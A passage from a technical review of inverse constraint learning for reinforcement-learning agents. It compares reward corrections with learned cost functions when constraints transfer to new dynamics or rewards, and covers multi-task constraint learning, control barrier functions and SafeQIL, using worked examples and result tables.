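The penalty can also fail when the rewards stay the same but the dynamics change. In the two-route example, a penalty of 2 on X reduces route A's total from 2 to 0, so the agent takes B, whose total is 1. If a landslide lengthens B and lowers its total to −1, the agent switches to A and crosses X.

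If the penalty is barely large enough, a small change in the rewards can make the forbidden route score higher than the safe one. Yue and colleagues give an example with the same rewards as the two-route example and a correction only slightly larger than 1 in size. With a correction of −1.1, the forbidden route scores 0.9 and the safe one 1. If the new environment adds 0.1 to the reward of the forbidden route and takes 0.1 from the safe one, the scores swap. A larger correction would have withstood this change, but the demonstrations do not determine how large it should be. Little in inverse reinforcement learning pushes the penalty higher once the learner behaves like the expert.

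Hugessen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They point out that their learned function equals an ICRL cost function up to a constant factor, so it can serve as a constraint in a new task with a new multiplier. Yue and colleagues instead add the correction to the new reward without rescaling it. Yue and colleagues' objection therefore applies to reusing the penalty unchanged, and is much weaker against learning the function without a multiplier and adding one later. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that, when rewards are unknown, explicit safety constraints are essential for transferring what was learned to new tasks efficiently.

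In the grid experiments, Yue and colleagues doubled the chance of a random move from 5% to 10% and raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. The corrections led to unsafe policies on the new grids, while the cost functions kept the total cost near zero and the reward near the expert's. The new rewards make this a severe test, because an unchanged correction is 15 times weaker relative to a reward that is 15 times larger. Someone who knew about the change could multiply the correction by 15 as well.

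They also transferred constraints between two versions of HalfCheetah. The new version raised all rewards by 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. Over three seeds, the correction failed to prevent violations in the new version, and the cost function did better. Because both changes happened together, we cannot tell which caused the failure. The test also used the basic version of the simpler method, with the clipped penalty, rather than the stronger full version.

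### What a transferred cost function guarantees

Yue and colleagues prove that under a hard constraint, an accurately learned cost function still penalizes every state and action that is forbidden in both environments and would earn more than the expert's choice in both. In the two-route example, entering the dead end Y would not earn more than the expert's choice, so under their theory Y gets no cost, even if the designers forbade it. If a new task puts the goal inside Y, the transferred function will not keep the agent out.

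The guarantee also depends on a budget of exactly zero, which a network with a sigmoid output cannot meet. With a soft constraint, a learned cost function can fail when the dynamics change. Yue and colleagues give an example in which a route crosses a cell with a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8 (omitting a discount that affects every number equally). A learned cost of 0.85 is enough to forbid the route. In the new environment, the agent enters the cell only 90% of the time, so the learned cost falls to 0.765 and the route appears to be within budget, although its true cost is 0.9.

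A change in reward alone does less damage, because the reward is not used to calculate a policy's cost. On one grid with a soft constraint, Yue and colleagues varied the reward at the goal from 1 to 2. The correction was safe up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6 onward, while the cost function was safe at all six values they tried.

A function that forbade everything the expert didn't do would be safe but might make the new task impossible, so Yue and colleagues also bound how much performance the agent loses. The bound depends on the error in the learned cost, the difference between the transition probabilities, and how well the learned cost works with the new reward under the old dynamics. It assumes that the agent explores every permitted state to some extent. It is also very loose, since with eight actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one of the terms multiplying the error is $8^{12}$, or about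 70 billion.

### From one robot to another

Anwar and colleagues tested transfer in 2021 using the wall at $x=-3$ from their Ant experiment. They kept each learned constraint network fixed and trained a new agent under it. One agent was an Ant with two of its four legs disabled, so only the dynamics changed. The other was Point, a simple robot that earns reward for moving counterclockwise around a circle of radius 10. About 40% of that circle lies behind the wall.

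With the constraint from MECL, both new agents performed as well as an expert. With the constraints from the binary classifier and the GAIL variant, both agents obeyed the rule, but these constraints forbade so much that the agents earned less than an agent with no constraint. They earned less even though the scoring ended an episode at the first violation, which cut the unconstrained agent's reward short.

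The result for the GAIL variant bears on Hugessen and colleagues' proposal. The variant adds its discriminator to the reward during training, but for the transfer, Anwar and colleagues used the discriminator as the cost in a constrained problem with a new multiplier. This made the agents safe, but it also enforced every false prohibition the discriminator had learned. Adding a multiplier later therefore works only if the learned function is close to zero in harmless places. The loss term in the newer method pushes the function toward zero, but only on the expert's own steps.

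The Point test was easier than it seems because the constraint networks did not have to learn that the rule concerned position, which would otherwise have been a large part of their task. Most of Ant's 113 state dimensions describe its body and have no counterpart in Point, so Anwar and colleagues retrained the networks for this test on Ant's $x$ and $y$ coordinates alone. The test on the damaged Ant did not need this step.

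### One constraint from several tasks

The tendency to forbid harmless places that the expert never visited becomes a bigger problem when a new task leads there. Multi-task inverse constraint learning (MT-ICL), the method from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), counters this by learning a single cost function from $K$ experts with different known rewards:

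$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_K>0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi_{E,k})-J_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi_k)\big].$$

In each round, MT-ICL trains a constrained policy for every task. It then updates $c$ by comparing the behavior of all the learners and all the experts, using only cost functions under which each expert stays within the budget.

Each task has its own multiplier. If breaking a soft constraint gains 1 in one task and 5 in another, the multipliers can settle near 1 and 5 while both tasks share the same cost function. Plain inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled data is not enough because no single penalty would be right for both tasks.

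A shared network can correct a false prohibition during training. If one expert doesn't use the long walk around the water but another needs it, prohibiting the walk keeps the second expert's learner off a path that expert always uses. The next comparison between the two then lowers the penalty on the walk again. A real obstacle doesn't cause this conflict, because every expert avoids it.

The experiment used an Ant robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column. The paper includes a map of the learned walls on a 10-by-10 grid that has 36 true wall cells and 64 open ones. The following table counts the errors in that map.

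| How the map was made | Open cells marked as wall | Wall cells missed |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 0 |
| Ten separate networks, average | 16 | 0 |
| Ten separate networks, maximum | 33 | 0 |
| One network for all ten tasks | 0 | 0 |

The map from one task marks seven of the ten goal cells as walls, so an agent that obeyed it could not complete most of the tasks. Combining ten separate networks by taking their maximum did not help, because it kept every false wall that each network had learned. The experts therefore have to share a network during training.

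The perfect score in the last row depends on the threshold for counting the network's output as a wall, which the paper does not specify. Training used all ten tasks, so the evidence that the constraint would work on a new task comes from the accuracy of the map.

The paper's theory gives two conditions for success on new tasks. To identify the constraint exactly, there must be as many suitably different experts as state-action pairs, and each expert must give up some reward to obey the constraint. A 7-by-7 grid with eight moves per cell would require 392 experts.

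The other condition is less strict and assumes that old and new tasks come from the same distribution. The learner can then approximately match the experts' safety and reward, on average over tasks. By the formula in the proof, the learner needs about 2,100 tasks to choose among 1,000 possible constraints for a 10-step task, with 95% confidence and an error of at most 1 in each estimated total. This is a worst-case figure, and the maze experiment shows that ten well-chosen tasks can be enough.

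Lindner and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that does not need known rewards because it treats everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe. Its learner may only mix behavior the experts have already shown. The MT-ICL paper argues that such a learner could do very badly on a new task.

### Barrier functions from learned constraints

A learned constraint can also correct a controller that already exists. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, from October 2025, does this with a variant of MT-ICL. A control barrier function $B(x)$ is positive in states where the system can remain safe, and zero at the edge of that region. The controller must satisfy

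$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\dot x + k\,B(x)\ge 0,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate at which the state changes. $B$ may therefore shrink no faster than $k$ times its current value. For a robot avoiding a disk of radius 1, $B$ can be the distance from the disk's center minus 1. With $k=1$, a robot 3 units from the center may approach at up to 2 units per second. At a distance of 1.1, the limit is 0.1. A safety filter takes the action that the original controller proposes and replaces it with the closest action that satisfies this condition.

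Training such a function requires examples of safe and unsafe states, and the constraint network supplies the labels:

1. Run the controller with the current safety filter, and train the constraint network to separate the states it visits from the expert's.
2. Run the controller without the filter, and label each state as unsafe if the network's output is above a threshold $\delta$.
3. Train the barrier function on these labels, and repeat.

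The paper compares this method with ROCBF, which treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and with a barrier function trained on the true labels. Each cell in the table shows the collision rate followed by the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Task | Learned labels | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot around a disk | 0% / 81% | 0% / 86% | 0% / 10% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% | 5% / 95% |
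| Car around a square | 1.8% / 98% | 0.3% / 99.6% | 69% / 6% |
| Quadrotor above the ground | 17% / 77% | 1.5% / 98% | 75% / 0% |

The learned labels worked almost as well as the true ones on the three simpler tasks, but the quadrotor collided far more often when trained with learned labels. Part of this increase came from a shortcut that delays training the barrier function until the last round. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate was 9%, and training took about 25% longer.

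The tests favored the method in one respect, because the experts were themselves controllers with safety filters, built on the same original controller. The method also forbids places that the experts had no reason to visit. In the disk task, the network marked regions far from the obstacle as unsafe. The results also depend on $\delta$, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across tasks. The paper suggests choosing it on validation data, but that requires someone who can recognize a failure.

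The filter does not use the reward, so it could in principle protect a controller with a different goal. It does require the dynamics, and the constraint behind it also depends on them, because an ideal constraint learner forbids every state from which failure is unavoidable, as well as failure itself. The cart in the earlier braking example needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but a second cart with brakes half as strong would need 4. A constraint learned from the first cart would allow the second to drive at that speed 3 metres from a wall, too close to stop in time. The paper describes how to use demonstrations from several tasks but does not test that version.

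### Putting safety into the action values

SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros published in February 2026, puts both reward and safety into its Q-values instead of recovering a constraint. They argue that this helps an agent return to safety after a mistake. Under the product formula, a single step with a feasibility of 0.1 gives an otherwise fully feasible trajectory a cost of 0.9. Four more such steps raise the cost only to 0.99999, so the agent gains little by returning to safety. This criticism applies more to MECL's theory than to its policy step, which adds up costs step by step.

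SafeQIL scores each step as $\phi r+(1-\phi)\log\phi$, where $\phi$ is higher in states that resemble the demonstrations, so an agent that strays from them can score more by returning. With a reward of 1 per step, an agent that spends one step at $\phi=0.1$ and the next four at $\phi=1$ scores about 2. If it spends all five at $\phi=0.1$, it scores about −10.

SafeQIL limits the Q-values in an unfamiliar state to the estimated value of the expert's action in the closest demonstrated state. If that action has a reward of 1, the next demonstrated step has a value of 4 and the discount factor is 0.9, the limit is $1+0.9\times4=4.6$. An unfamiliar action with an estimated value of 8 then incurs a loss for exceeding the limit by 3.4. The formal objective sets a stricter limit, the lowest value of any demonstrated step. This would be unreasonably low near the start of a long task, because the value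 of a demonstration's last step may be only a single reward.

SafeQIL's mixed results against ICRL methods came from the same tasks that people had demonstrated, so they do not measure transfer.

SafeQIL's score is still a kind of reward correction, but larger rewards are less likely to outweigh it because $\phi$ also shrinks the reward itself. Suppose a familiar step with $\phi=0.9$ earns 1. An unfamiliar step with $\phi=0.1$ would have to earn about 30 to score higher. Under GACL's formula, which adds $\log\phi$ to the full reward, 3.2 would be enough. On a new task, SafeQIL could instead be too cautious. If the goal lies outside the demonstrated region, the discriminator will rate even the safe route there as unfamiliar, and SafeQIL will discourage the agent from taking it.
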